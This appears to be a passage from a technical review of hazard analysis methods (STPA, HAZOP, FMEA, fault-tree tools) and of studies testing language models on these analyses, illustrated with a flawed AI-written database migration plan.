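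The analysis depends on the analyst's model of the system. If the analyst leaves the billing system out of the control structure, the rest of the analysis may never cover it. Leveson and Thomas reply that the structure can be incomplete at first, because later steps help reveal what is missing. They add that confusing a command with feedback usually does little harm, since the analyst will consider the same problem in another step.

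This reply works better for missing feedback than for a missing controller. If the agent gets no information from the old database, the analyst can see the gap between their boxes in the diagram. If the billing system is left out, nothing in the diagram shows that it is missing. However, Leveson and Thomas's list of possible causes includes conflicting commands from other controllers. An analyst who considers this cause will ask what else can write to the database, though someone still has to know the answer or be able to look it up.

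STPA produces a list of scenarios without estimating how likely they are. Leveson and Thomas defend this as deliberate. They object to assigning probabilities to software and people, and they say that engineers on real projects often dismiss hazards with reasonable causes as extremely unlikely. They also describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

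An approver with 96 scenarios needs to know where to start. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the losses, since every scenario traces back to at least one of them. Google's Maps team considers how many ways a scenario can occur and, more importantly, how much it would cost to prevent. The number of ways is only a crude substitute for likelihood, because one common cause may matter more than ten rare ones. But prioritizing cheap remedies makes sense while a plan is still only text. Moving the backup to another account would be worthwhile even if nobody knew how likely the company was to need it.

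STPA has no test for whether an analysis is complete. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are "provably complete", so an analyst doesn't need to look for a fifth, but this doesn't guarantee that the analyst will think of every context within each type. Someone could fill in all four rows for "delete" and still not know that the database holds the only record of consent. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso go too far when they describe the output of STPA as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss.

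An approver has no simple way to tell how much an analysis has missed. The nuclear regulator's staff said they lacked specific enough criteria for evaluating the results of a hazard analysis. At Google, the seven flaws in the road-closure system were found in about a fifth of its control structure, and nobody has reported how many were in the rest.

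## Automated hazard analysis before language models

Engineers were using programs to analyze hazards long before language models could write an analysis. These programs can reduce uncertainty about what a human analyst has missed, because they can check every combination in a model of the system. The system model has to describe the parts, how each can go wrong and how they affect one another, in a form that a computer can search.

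### Tracing deviations through a plant

A typical HAZOP in the 1990s took one to eight weeks and cost about $10,000 a week, according to *HAZOPExpert* (Vaidhyanathan, Venkatasubramanian and Dyke, 1996). The paper describes a program, developed at Purdue University, that traced deviations through a signed graph. Each node is a quantity, such as a flow or a temperature, which can be normal, high, low or zero. An arrow from one quantity to another shows that the first affects the second. The arrow has a plus sign if the two move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions.

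A graph for a cooled reactor might have three nodes:

cooling-water flow —(−)→ temperature —(+)→ pressure

If the deviation is "high temperature", the program finds causes by following the arrows backward. The arrow from cooling-water flow to temperature has a minus sign, so the program looks for causes of low flow and finds a failed pump listed in the model. It finds consequences by following the arrows forward. The arrow from temperature to pressure has a plus sign, so the program looks for consequences of high pressure and finds a leak of flammable vapour. Multiplying the signs along the whole path gives a minus, so less cooling water means higher pressure.

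Signs alone don't always determine the net effect. If a high temperature also opens a vent, one path raises the pressure and another lowers it, and the graph doesn't show which effect is stronger.

The Purdue researchers kept general knowledge separate from facts about a particular plant, so nobody had to write a new pump model for each one. The program had a library of graphs for 15 kinds of equipment, including pumps, tanks and heat exchangers. An engineer supplied the plant's drawing and the properties of its materials, and the program connected the graphs to match the drawing.

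### Comparisons with human teams

Vaidhyanathan and colleagues tested the program on a refinery unit that removes ammonia and hydrogen sulphide from waste water. A human team had already considered 135 deviations and recorded 32 causes and 32 consequences. The program found all of them. It could analyse 734 deviations in about an hour. The number was higher because the program examined each pipe and vessel separately, while the team had grouped them. The program also traced effects further, for example following a low level in the first drum through the rest of the unit until oil clogged a column at the far end.

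The program also reported causes and consequences that the team hadn't, mainly because it used worst-case assumptions, whereas the engineers used their knowledge of actual temperatures and quantities to dismiss effects that wouldn't happen. In this comparison, the program missed nothing the team had recorded. But the researchers didn't count how many of the extra results were real hazards, so we can't tell how much of an engineer's time the program would waste.

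The program couldn't apply REVERSE or OTHER THAN, the guide word the researchers used for maintenance, startup and shutdown. Bridges and Clark's list of accidents suggests that this was a serious gap. Zhao's *Knowledge engineering framework for automated HAZOP analysis* describes a later Purdue system that is better suited to plans because it represented the process as a Petri net, a diagram that shows which operations can follow which.

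In *An Expert User's Trial of the Hazid System for Computer-Aided Hazop Emulation*, McCoy, Crawley and Chung (2004) tested Hazid, a similar program from Loughborough University, on a training drawing that contained deliberate mistakes. The analysis took less than 35 seconds. By their rule of thumb of three hours' discussion for each major item, a team would have needed about 27 hours for the plant's nine items. But an engineer still had to prepare the drawing first, which took about three hours. At least half of that time went on redrawing that a company wouldn't usually have to do.

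Hazid produced about 150 groups of results, which filled 24 screens. Crawley, an experienced safety engineer, had to separate the serious results from the trivial, and found this more intense than a team meeting. Some results made little sense for the plant, such as high pressure coming from a system downstream. Hazid also missed leaks inside a heat exchanger because one of its rules wasn't working. But it immediately exposed a mistake in the redrawn pipework, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed until the meeting.

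A human HAZOP of part of the same drawing had found at least 35 errors. McCoy and colleagues don't report how many of these Hazid found, which would have been the most useful result. They predict that the program will remove about half of the simple mistakes and non-issues from later meetings, but McCoy worked for the company that was bringing Hazid to market.

### Searching for combinations of faults

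HAZOPExpert traced each deviation separately, so it had the same difficulty with combinations as a human HAZOP team. Model-based safety analysis deals with combinations directly.

HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies) is one of the best-known tools. Engineers annotate each component with the ways its output can go wrong, either from a fault in the component or from a wrong input. For step 3 of the database plan, the annotation might be "the copied addresses are wrong if the script shortens them, or if they were already wrong in the old database". The program starts from a loss and follows the connections backward, replacing each wrong input with its causes until it has a complete fault tree. It can then produce FMEA tables from the trees.

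With HiP-HOPS, the engineer has to work out how each component passes on a failure. Other tools derive more of this from a model of how the system behaves. Engineers using AltaRica, a formal modelling language, describe each component's states and the events that change them, including failures, and software explores what can follow. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that adds faults to a model of the system's normal behaviour and searches for combinations that lead to the loss. The engineer builds the model and chooses the faults from a library. One of these is "stuck at", in which a value stops changing. In the database plan, the result of step 4 might be stuck at "pass".

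The tools search for minimal cut sets. A cut set is a set of faults that can together cause the loss. As *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) explains, it is minimal if no smaller set taken from it is also a cut set. Checking every combination separately soon becomes impractical, since 24 possible faults have more than 16 million combinations. The tools instead turn the model into logical formulas and use solvers that can rule out many combinations at once.

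### The shared storage account as a cut set

Suppose an engineer wants to know how the company could lose its customers' correct addresses for good. The model includes three faults:

- *C*: the copying shortens the addresses.
- *K*: the check malfunctions and passes a bad copy.
- *B*: the backup is unreadable.

Deleting the old database is part of the plan, so it doesn't count as a fault. The answer depends on how much the model includes:

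| What the model includes | Minimal cut set | Faults needed |
|---|---|---|
| The six steps, with the backup stored separately and a check that compares addresses | {*C*, *K*, *B*} | 3 |
| The same, but with the backup in the storage account that step 6 deletes | {*C*, *K*} | 2 |
| The shared account, and a check that compares only row counts | {*C*} | 1 |

In the second row, the backup disappears every time the plan runs, so it no longer matters whether it was readable. In the third, the check passes shortened addresses even when it works as written. If *C* and *B* each happen once in 100 moves, *K* happens once in ten and all three are independent, the chance of the loss rises from 1 in 100,000 in the first row to 1 in 1,000 in the second and 1 in 100 in the third. These estimates differ only because the engineer described the same plan differently.

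A cut set with one member is a single point of failure. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020), which concerns nuclear plants, recommends dealing with these first, then the next smallest sets. This order assumes that losses needing fewer faults are more likely. That is a reasonable starting point when nobody has reliable probabilities, but it can mislead. Three independent faults that each happen in half of all moves will coincide in one move out of eight, far more often than a single fault that happens once in 1,000 moves.

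The same approach can reveal a plan that causes a loss without any fault. If the loss is "the company can't show who consented", and the model includes the location of the consent records, the search returns an empty cut set because following the plan is enough to cause the loss. It would do the same for the billing records if the model included the nightly job. This is an advantage over FMEA, which has no row for a step that works as written. But the engineer still has to name the loss and include the relevant facts in the model.

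xSAP also lets engineers define a common cause, one event that triggers several faults. Bittner and colleagues give the example of debris from a burst engine damaging several parts of an aircraft. For the database plan, an engineer could enter "the storage account closes" as a common cause that removes both the old database and the backup. A model in which the backup is only a box labelled "backup" would give no reason to do so. The company might be able to export storage locations from its cloud settings, and keep the model up to date as they change.

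Boeing has evaluated xSAP on an industrial-sized case, the wheel brakes of an aircraft. *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) reports the study, which used formal models to repeat an aviation standards body's informal comparison of several brake designs. The study shows that engineers can apply the method to realistic aircraft systems. Bittner and colleagues give no figures for the time it saves or the faults it finds that engineers would have missed.

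### Generating unsafe control actions

An analyst using STPA has to think of the contexts in which a command would be unsafe. Before co-writing the STPA handbook, Thomas developed a way to generate possible contexts. The method describes each context using variables, each with a short list of possible values. Once engineers have chosen the variables, a program can list every combination of values, and the engineers decide which are hazardous.

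For step 6, two yes-or-no variables produce four contexts:

| Does any program still write to the old database? | Does everything the company needs also exist outside the storage account? | If the agent deletes the database | If the agent doesn't delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Unsafe: new charges have nowhere to go | Safe |
| Yes | No | Unsafe: the company loses information and new charges | Safe |
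| No | Yes | Safe | Unsafe: personal data stays where nobody looks after it |
| No | No | Unsafe: the company loses information | Safe |

A program can turn the table into a rule that the agent must delete the database when the answers are "no" and "yes", and must not delete it otherwise.

The program can also find contexts in which both choices are unsafe. The *STPA Primer*, an earlier guide to the method, gives the example of a steam valve in a nuclear plant. If a pipe leaks, leaving the valve open is hazardous, but closing it is also hazardous if the other cooling systems can't cope. No rule for the valve can avoid both hazards, so the engineers have to change the design or choose the lesser hazard.

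The number of contexts grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 contexts for each command, and engineers have to judge each context twice, once for giving the command and once for not giving it. They can limit the number of contexts by using broad variables, such as "emergency" for fire, smoke or a gas leak. *FSTPA-I* describes a similar formal framework in which engineers also specify the safety constraints and the timing of commands.

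The results so far are encouraging but informal. The *STPA Primer* reports that when STPA's developers applied Thomas's method to tables they had made earlier with help from expert reviewers, they "invariably found missing entries". The *Primer* doesn't report how many entries were missing or how many of them mattered.

The *Primer* acknowledges that the results are complete only for the conditions that engineers consider, and only if they judge each context correctly. It regards a wrong judgement as more likely than a missing condition, which may be true for engineers who know their system well. With an AI's plan, a missing condition seems at least as likely, because nobody may have told the planner about it. Broad variables help less than they seem to. For example, the second question in the table covers the consent records, but someone who has never heard of them will answer "yes" and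 the program will allow the deletion.

### A planner that examines its own plan

All of these tools analyse a system or plan that someone gives them. *Anticipatory Thinking* (Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, 2019) proposed adding the analysis to an AI planner, which would look for weaknesses in its own plan and change it before acting. The proposal was for a traditional planner, which represents each action by its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and its effects.

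The planner first looks for conditions that many steps need but few steps establish. It records each as ⟨*a*, *p*, *e*⟩, where *a* is the condition, *p* is the number of steps that need it and *e* is the number of times something establishes it before its first use. It then searches its model for "conditioning events", which could make the condition false at the wrong time. Finally, it adds actions that would reduce the damage.

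In their example, an agent has to cross a grid in eight moves. Every move requires it to be free to move, which is true at the start, so the planner records ⟨can move, 8, 1⟩. Wind could blow the agent into a sandpit at any of four points, and digging itself out would take three actions. The planner therefore adds two actions at the start, buying and packing a grappling hook. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer score the change by multiplying the share of identified events that it addresses by one minus the ratio of its cost to its potential benefit:

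4/4 × (1 − 2/12) = 0.83

The 12 comes from saving three digging actions at each of four points. But the agent still needs one action to get out with the hook, so it saves only two each time. The score should be 1 − 2/8, or 0.75.

A more serious weakness is that the score counts only events the planner has identified. A planner that found one danger out of ten and dealt with it cheaply could score higher than one that found all ten and dealt with eight. The score also leaves out how likely the wind is. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer chose this because they wanted to reward preparation whether or not the danger materialised, but as a result the score can't show whether the hook is worth buying.

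In the database plan, step 2 establishes that the old database isn't changing, and the four later steps depend on this. A planner would record ⟨old database unchanging, 4, 1⟩ and look for anything that could change the database. If its model included the billing job, it would find flaw (a) and could add a step to redirect the job.

It would probably miss flaw (c), the misplaced backup. No step in the plan uses the backup, so the planner would record ⟨backup exists, 0, 1⟩ and flag no weakness. The same would be true of any safeguard that matters only when something else goes wrong. An engineer could fix this by adding "a backup exists in another account" as a precondition for deletion, but would first have to recognise the danger. Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer left a working implementation and experiments for future work.

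### The cost of building the model

In each of these approaches, the search takes little computer time, and most of the human work goes into building the model. Elhosary and Moselhi list the drawbacks of seven HAZOP expert systems from 2010 to 2023, and describe two as more expensive than an ordinary HAZOP. Large plants take a long time to model and are easy to model wrongly, and even a program that reasons perfectly can then produce a convincing table of wrong results.

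The time spent building models is easier to justify for chemical plants than for one-off plans. Plants contain many similar pumps and valves, so engineers can reuse the models, and detailed drawings usually exist already. If a model of a company's databases takes 40 hours to build and saves two hours on each plan, the company has to use it on 20 plans to recover the time.

Full automation remained rare in commercial software. *Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) examined 18 products. Ten mainly provided templates for people to fill in, and six added libraries of items such as guidewords and common causes. Only two used AI. Kairos HAZOP Assistant traces failures through a model of what each piece of equipment does, but still needs experienced people to interpret complicated scenarios. SALUS HAZOP AI uses a language model, so engineers can give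 it a written description of the equipment instead of a formal model.

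## How well language models carry out FMEA, HAZOP and STPA

An engineer can paste a plan into a language model, ask for an FMEA and soon have a full table, without building a formal model first. The table may still be a poor analysis, because filling in every part of a worksheet, naming real hazards and rating them are separate abilities, and a language model that is good at one may be poor at the others.

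### Early tests with ChatGPT

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) used the early 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3, to help with an STPA of a water heater. They described three versions of the heater, from a simple tank with a thermometer to a system with valves and a heat exchanger. They asked 78 questions based on the types of unsafe control action, such as whether switching the heater on too early could make the water leaving the tank hotter than 90°C. They marked every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

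Fifty of the 78 answers (64%) contained something correct and useful, but only about 35% of the words were correct and useful. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex. One ChatGPT answer said the inflow valve could not affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank, although the incoming water has a cooling effect. Diemert and Weber still found the explanations valuable, because checking them often led to new ideas.

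They had told ChatGPT that the only dangerous events were the ones they listed. In preliminary trials without that sentence, it had suggested others, such as the water freezing. The experiment therefore tested the model's ability to explain known hazards more than its ability to discover new ones. Discovery matters more for the database plan, because nobody has told the planner that losing the consent records would be a problem.

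*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways for experts to use ChatGPT when applying STPA to an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. In the simplest, the experts named the system and the method, and ChatGPT did the rest. In the other two, the experts consulted ChatGPT repeatedly, and in one of these information passed in both directions. Compared with published expert analyses, ChatGPT was too unreliable alone, but more exchange between it and the experts could produce better results than experts working alone. Prompts written for STPA made ChatGPT's answers more relevant but less comprehensive.

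Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas tested ChatGPT with GPT-4 in 2024 and found about half of its STPA output correct, according to Raeisdanaei and colleagues. A year later, Raeisdanaei's team reported much better results with GPT-4o. They gave it a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system and lists of losses and hazards. Annotators judged 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of its 50 causal scenarios (98%) correct and useful.

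The 98% figure is hard to trust. The list of hazards included several from unrelated examples in the STPA handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios dealt with these. One described how a communication error could stop a satellite from collecting scientific data. The annotators accepted all 22, although a scenario about a satellite is of little use to an engineer working on aircraft brakes. The braking example also came from the handbook, which GPT-4o may have seen in training.

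A model given the handbook may still not follow it. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides from an MIT workshop, describes uploading the handbook and asking ChatGPT for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. None of the hazards it listed complied with the handbook. Entries such as "Thermal Control System Malfunction" name a faulty part as a hazard, a beginner's mistake that Leveson and Thomas warn about.

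### Keeping to the method

Later models also had trouble following a method from start to finish. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) without human help. FRAM examines how ordinary variations in different activities can combine to cause trouble. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept closer to the requested format, but neither model used systems thinking or followed up on its earlier answers. Failing to follow up is a serious weakness in STPA, because each step starts from the results of the previous one.

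In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 invent two accident scenarios in which a steam generator tube ruptures at a nuclear plant. The model then used IDHEAS-ECA, a human reliability method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to analyse how the operators might fail. Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis.

The accidents were technically coherent, with realistic procedures and instrument readings, but the analysis didn't follow the method. Claude skipped the narrative of events, the timeline and the task analysis, which should all come before the search for ways the operators could fail. It used terms from other methods and treated closely linked actions as separate failures. It also drew conclusions about the "dominant" failure modes without calculating any probabilities.

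Claude had no information about a particular plant, so all the details came from its training data. Hildebrandt and Arigi noticed that two of the pressure settings might belong to different plant designs. The database plan carries a similar risk, because a model that has learned how companies usually move databases could write a convincing analysis of this move without knowing that the billing job exists.

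### When similar wording hides a wrong hazard

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini on HAZOP, giving each the same prompt and the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments. All four models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to one prepared by experts, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were semantically valid.

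Both results can be true because similarity and validity are different things. Lee and colleagues report similarity as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision (*P*) is the share of the model's text that matches the expert's, and recall (*R*) is the share of the expert's text that the model reproduces:

*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose an expert writes "valve closed by mistake stops flow to the tank and pressure rises upstream". A model writes the same sentence but ends it with "downstream". Twelve of the 13 words match, so a word-by-word comparison gives an F1 score of 92%. But the model's version is wrong, and an engineer who relied on it might put a pressure alarm on the wrong side of the valve.

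More advanced measures compare how words are typically used as well as how they are spelled, but they may not solve the problem, because "upstream" and "downstream" appear in similar sentences. HAZOP worksheets probably also score highly because they share so much standard language, such as guidewords and equipment names.

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, averaging 34.3 per worksheet. At the validity rates Lee and colleagues found, only about 7 to 13 of these would be valid, and an engineer would have to pick them out from more than 20 others. The models' safeguards were also mostly procedural, which tend to depend on people remembering to follow them, whereas a relief valve or an interlock can work without anyone's attention.

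Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, found a similar gap in other engineering documents. They had several models write parts of a systems engineering document that a human expert had already produced. With careful prompting, the models produced versions that language-processing algorithms couldn't distinguish from the expert's. On closer reading, these versions had serious faults, including requirements that the models had settled too early, numbers with no basis and unnecessary detail.

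The expert's worksheet is an imperfect standard too. Shebl's two hospital teams had few failures in common, so either team's list would have scored poorly against the other's. A model that finds a real hazard the expert missed may get a lower similarity score. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had this problem when they asked GPT-4o to link hazards to losses and compared its answers with the STPA handbook. Some of the model's apparent mistakes were sensible, such as linking unnecessary exposure to radiation with physical injury, a connection the handbook had left out.

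Experts can avoid this problem by judging each scenario on its merits, as long as they are stricter than the annotators who accepted the satellite scenario. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) used a language model for a HAZOP of a portable water production system. They divided the work into several prompts, gave the model examples and had it reason in steps. Experts on the system then assessed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Fulford and colleagues see a role for such prompting in the early stages of hazard identification, as an addition to the usual HAZOP process.

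*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes another multi-step workflow, which writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. HAZOPExpert worked at a similar pace in the 1990s, so the speed alone is not a great advance. Liang and Sin compared different workflows and asked experts for their opinions because few industrial HAZOPs are available to check the results against.

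### Failure modes that experts hadn't listed

A model that makes many poor suggestions can still be useful if people can recognise the good ones. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) looked for new failure modes in the Radiation Planning Assistant. This web service from MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas plans radiotherapy automatically. Experts had already carried out two FMEAs of the service, the larger of which listed 290 failure modes.

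The team included medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers, all with at least three years' experience of the service. Each member worked with one of four models: ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning-14B or OpenAI's OSS-120B. Members chose their own prompts. For example, one supplied the user manual, while others asked about particular kinds of error.

The models produced 190 candidate failure modes. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, leaving 79 that the earlier FMEAs hadn't listed. Three of these had an RPN above 125, the team's threshold for high risk, and all three concerned unclear responsibility. In the highest-ranked failure, staff skip a quality check because they assume the software or a colleague has already done it. Two groups of users in South Africa found the risk plausible, although their own procedures made it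 less likely.

This is encouraging because the models added failure modes after experts had already searched the same system twice. But Nair and colleagues didn't have a comparable team search again without a model, so some of the 79 failure modes might have emerged because knowledgeable people took another look. The highest-ranked one also resembled an entry in an earlier FMEA, "necessary physics QA not performed", though the team argued that it had a different cause.

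### Letting code control the structure

If an engineer asks a model to "list hazards", the model also determines what the list covers and when it ends. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* warns that such prompts often produce inconsistently structured answers that are hard to trace. Some newer tools leave the structure to ordinary code and have the model supply only the content. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, describe a tool that does this for STPA:

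1. An engineer writes a short description of the system and lists its possible control actions.
2. The model proposes losses, hazards and a control structure.
3. The code creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action.
4. The model fills each slot with a specific unsafe control action or explains why that type doesn't apply.
5. The code creates a new slot for each unsafe control action, and the model fills it with a safety constraint.
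6. Eight validators, which are fixed checks in the code, examine the text. They look for problems such as vague words, constraints with no responsible controller and unverified references to safety standards.
7. The engineer can run several models on the same system and compare their results.

If the validators find errors, the tool won't produce a PDF or send the analysis by email unless the engineer records a reason for overriding them. It always saves a draft that the engineer can read and correct.

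For the database plan, the code would create four slots for the agent's command to delete the old database. One would cover a deletion that works as intended, the case that leads toward the consent records. The model couldn't skip this slot, but it could still answer poorly.

However, the code creates slots only for the controllers that the model proposed in step 2. The slots guarantee that the model responds to every question about those controllers, but if the model left out the billing system, the worksheet would have no slots for it and would look just as complete.

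This may explain much of the variation between models. Tetteh and colleagues tested five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183 unsafe control actions per system and GPT-4o averaged 45, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 in between. The code created slots by the same rule each time, so the models must have proposed different control structures or marked different numbers of slots as not applicable.

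The tool also recorded "not applicable" in eight slots where DeepSeek V3's answer broke off before the end. An engineer can find the cause in the log, but someone reading only the worksheet might think the model had ruled out a hazard.

The validators also have limits, because they mostly check how a statement is written. For example, the constraint "the AI agent shall compare the row counts within 60 seconds of finishing the copy" meets two of the main requirements, because it names a controller and sets a measurable condition. But it would leave flaw (b), the weak check, in place.

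Comparing models could reveal some of these problems, but the tool's standard comparison relies on shared words. It removes common words such as "the", then divides the number of words two entries share by the number of distinct words across both, and counts a score of at least 0.4 as a match. "Agent deletes old database early" and "agent removes previous database prematurely" share two of eight distinct words, a score of 0.25, so the tool would treat them as a disagreement. When Tetteh and colleagues tried a measure based on meaning, match rates for most kinds of entry were 43 to 61 percentage points higher.

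Even a perfect comparison couldn't confirm that an entry was right. Two models given the same description of the database plan might both list the website as the only system that writes to the old database, because neither has information about the billing job.

### Stronger and weaker pairs of models

Tetteh and colleagues also used the tool to analyse its own design. They had drawn up 21 principles for the analysis, such as considering all four types of unsafe control action and not inventing standards. They also had eight governance principles for how the tool should operate, such as logging every request to a model. They then searched the models' analyses for signs of these principles.

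| Models | Principles in the instructions | Analysis principles recovered (of 21) | Governance principles recovered (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | All 29 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | All 29 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | None | 14 | 6 |

The first two rows suggest that the choice of model matters a lot. The stronger pair also recovered all eight governance principles when it analysed a different tool, a code-review assistant. But both pairs had the principles in their instructions, so these scores don't show that the models could have worked them out unaided.

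The third row is stranger because the weaker pair scored higher without the principles. In an earlier, exploratory run, coverage of the governance principles had instead jumped to the maximum when the models received the strongest set of instructions. That effect disappeared when Tetteh and colleagues repeated the test with settings that reduce random variation. Over three such runs, the weaker pair recovered an average of 4.7 governance principles without the instructions and 3.0 with all of them. The researchers attribute most of the differences between sets of instructions to noise.

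The scoring method adds to the uncertainty because it counts a principle as recovered if certain patterns of words appear, which gives longer analyses more chances to score. The governance score rose from 3 to 8 when the tool's description grew from 227 to 490 words with no added components. Safety engineers haven't independently assessed the analyses, so a score of 18 out of 21 doesn't mean that the stronger pair found 86% of the real hazards.

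Specific instructions did improve the models' answers in another experiment. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests likely to provoke faults such as invented references or excessive confidence. Adding the 21 analysis principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. This is evidence that the principles make a model more careful, and weaker evidence that they help it find hazards.

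*Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes a similar structure with more emphasis on evidence. At each step, the model would use only permitted sources and would mark any claim without one as "unsupported". For instance, general guidance could define a factor that affects human performance but couldn't serve as evidence of how a particular plant staffs its control room. A person would review the results before the analysis went further.

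This could be useful for the database plan. If a model wrote "the company has another record of customers' consent", the claim would remain unsupported until someone supplied evidence. Hildebrandt also recommends test cases with missing documents, in which the correct response is to report the gap. The proposal is untested, but such cases would measure whether a model identifies missing information, which a similarity score can't measure.

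### Rating the hazards

Experts may accept a failure mode that a model proposes but disagree with the model's rating of it. Nair and colleagues' models gave the 79 new failure modes an average RPN of 110, compared with 36 from the experts. The models' ratings were slightly lower than the experts' for occurrence, but much higher for severity (7.3 against 4.1) and difficulty of detection (5.4 against 2.8). The models' average RPN was close to the high-risk threshold of 125.

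The procedure may have exaggerated the difference, because the team kept the highest RPN when several models suggested the same failure mode. The experts' ratings may also be wrong, since specialists often disagree about RPNs.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that uses 3,000 hazard analyses collected from the car industry. All concern a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the traffic, weather, speed and other conditions vary. Safety engineers had rated each case for exposure (how often the situation occurs), severity and controllability (how easily people could avoid the harm). An industry standard combines these ratings into a safety level. The lowest, QM, requires only ordinary quality management. The levels above it run from A to D, and none of these cases was higher than C.

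Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, two versions of Qwen3.5, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. Each model received three worked examples with every case. Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored their written answers by comparing them with the engineers'. On a sample of 180, its scores correlated strongly with experts' ratings.

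All nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 at identifying who was at risk when they answered without writing out their reasoning. They were much worse at explaining how the malfunction would lead to a dangerous event in the given situation. The best score for this was 0.20, and the models often left out important circumstances. This low score suggests that a plausible description may still get the cause of the danger wrong, although Wu and colleagues regard hazard analysis as the models' stronger side.

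GPT-5.5 had the highest macro-F1 score for the safety level, at 0.261. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each level, so rare levels count as much as common ones. GPT-5.5 assigned the correct level in 41.5% of cases. One version of Qwen3.5 reached 53.3% when it wrote out its reasoning, but its macro-F1 score was slightly lower, at 0.247. A model can get more answers right by assigning a common level more often, even if it often misses the rare, more serious ones.

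The engineers who reviewed the cases agreed about 90% of the time before discussing them, so human disagreement is unlikely to explain most of the models' errors. But the engineers were checking existing analyses, and they might have agreed less if they had rated every case from scratch.

Code can look up the safety level from the three ratings, but it can't correct wrong ratings. Controllability was the hardest rating for the models, with a best macro-F1 score of 0.216. To assess it, a model has to judge what drivers and other people could do in each situation.

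Newer models may do better. SAFARI appeared in September 2026, so it didn't include models released later that autumn, and most of the other studies used considerably older ones. SAFARI's cases also involve only one kind of malfunction, so the scores might differ for other hazards.

Having the models write out their reasoning often made their ratings worse. Across all nine, the share of level A, B and C cases that they wrongly rated as QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For level C alone, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. These models often underrated serious hazards, whereas the models in Nair and colleagues' study gave higher ratings than the experts. An approver therefore can't correct for a model's errors by raising or lowering all its ratings. If the company used such ratings to decide which hazards to show the approver, a model could identify the misplaced backup but rate it too low for the approver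 to see it.

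## Asking an AI planner to foresee how its own plan fails

A company that doesn't want to find a separate analyst for every plan could ask the AI that wrote the plan to look for failures before anyone carries it out. This takes little more than an extra prompt, and the planner already has the task and its reasons for each step in view. But it may repeat its own mistakes, for example by approving the row count for the same reason it chose it.

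Researchers have asked models to check their own plans for possible failures before answering, while writing each step and after finishing the plan. Their results suggest that telling a model what to look for helps more than having it think longer.

### Listing harms before answering

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *InvThink*, have a language model think about harm before it writes anything for the user. The model follows four steps:

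1. List the harms that a response could cause.
2. Work out the consequences of each harm.
3. Turn these into constraints on the response.
4. Write the response within those constraints.

Ordinarily, a model generates a response *y* to a request *x* with probability *p*(*y* | *x*). InvThink adds an intermediate text *z* = (*H*, *A*, *M*), where *H* is the harms, *A* is the analysis of their consequences and *M* is the constraints. The model generates *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*) and then the response from *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*), so the constraints are already in its context when it starts to answer.

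A model asked to plan the database move might list lost records as a harm and add the constraint "keep a recoverable copy until someone has checked the new database". This resembles the start of STPA, where the analyst derives safety constraints from losses. Kim and colleagues call the method "premortem reasoning", but a premortem team examines an existing plan, whereas the model in InvThink lists harms before the plan exists. The method might therefore lead the model to include a backup, but it can't detect that the plan puts the backup in the wrong storage account.

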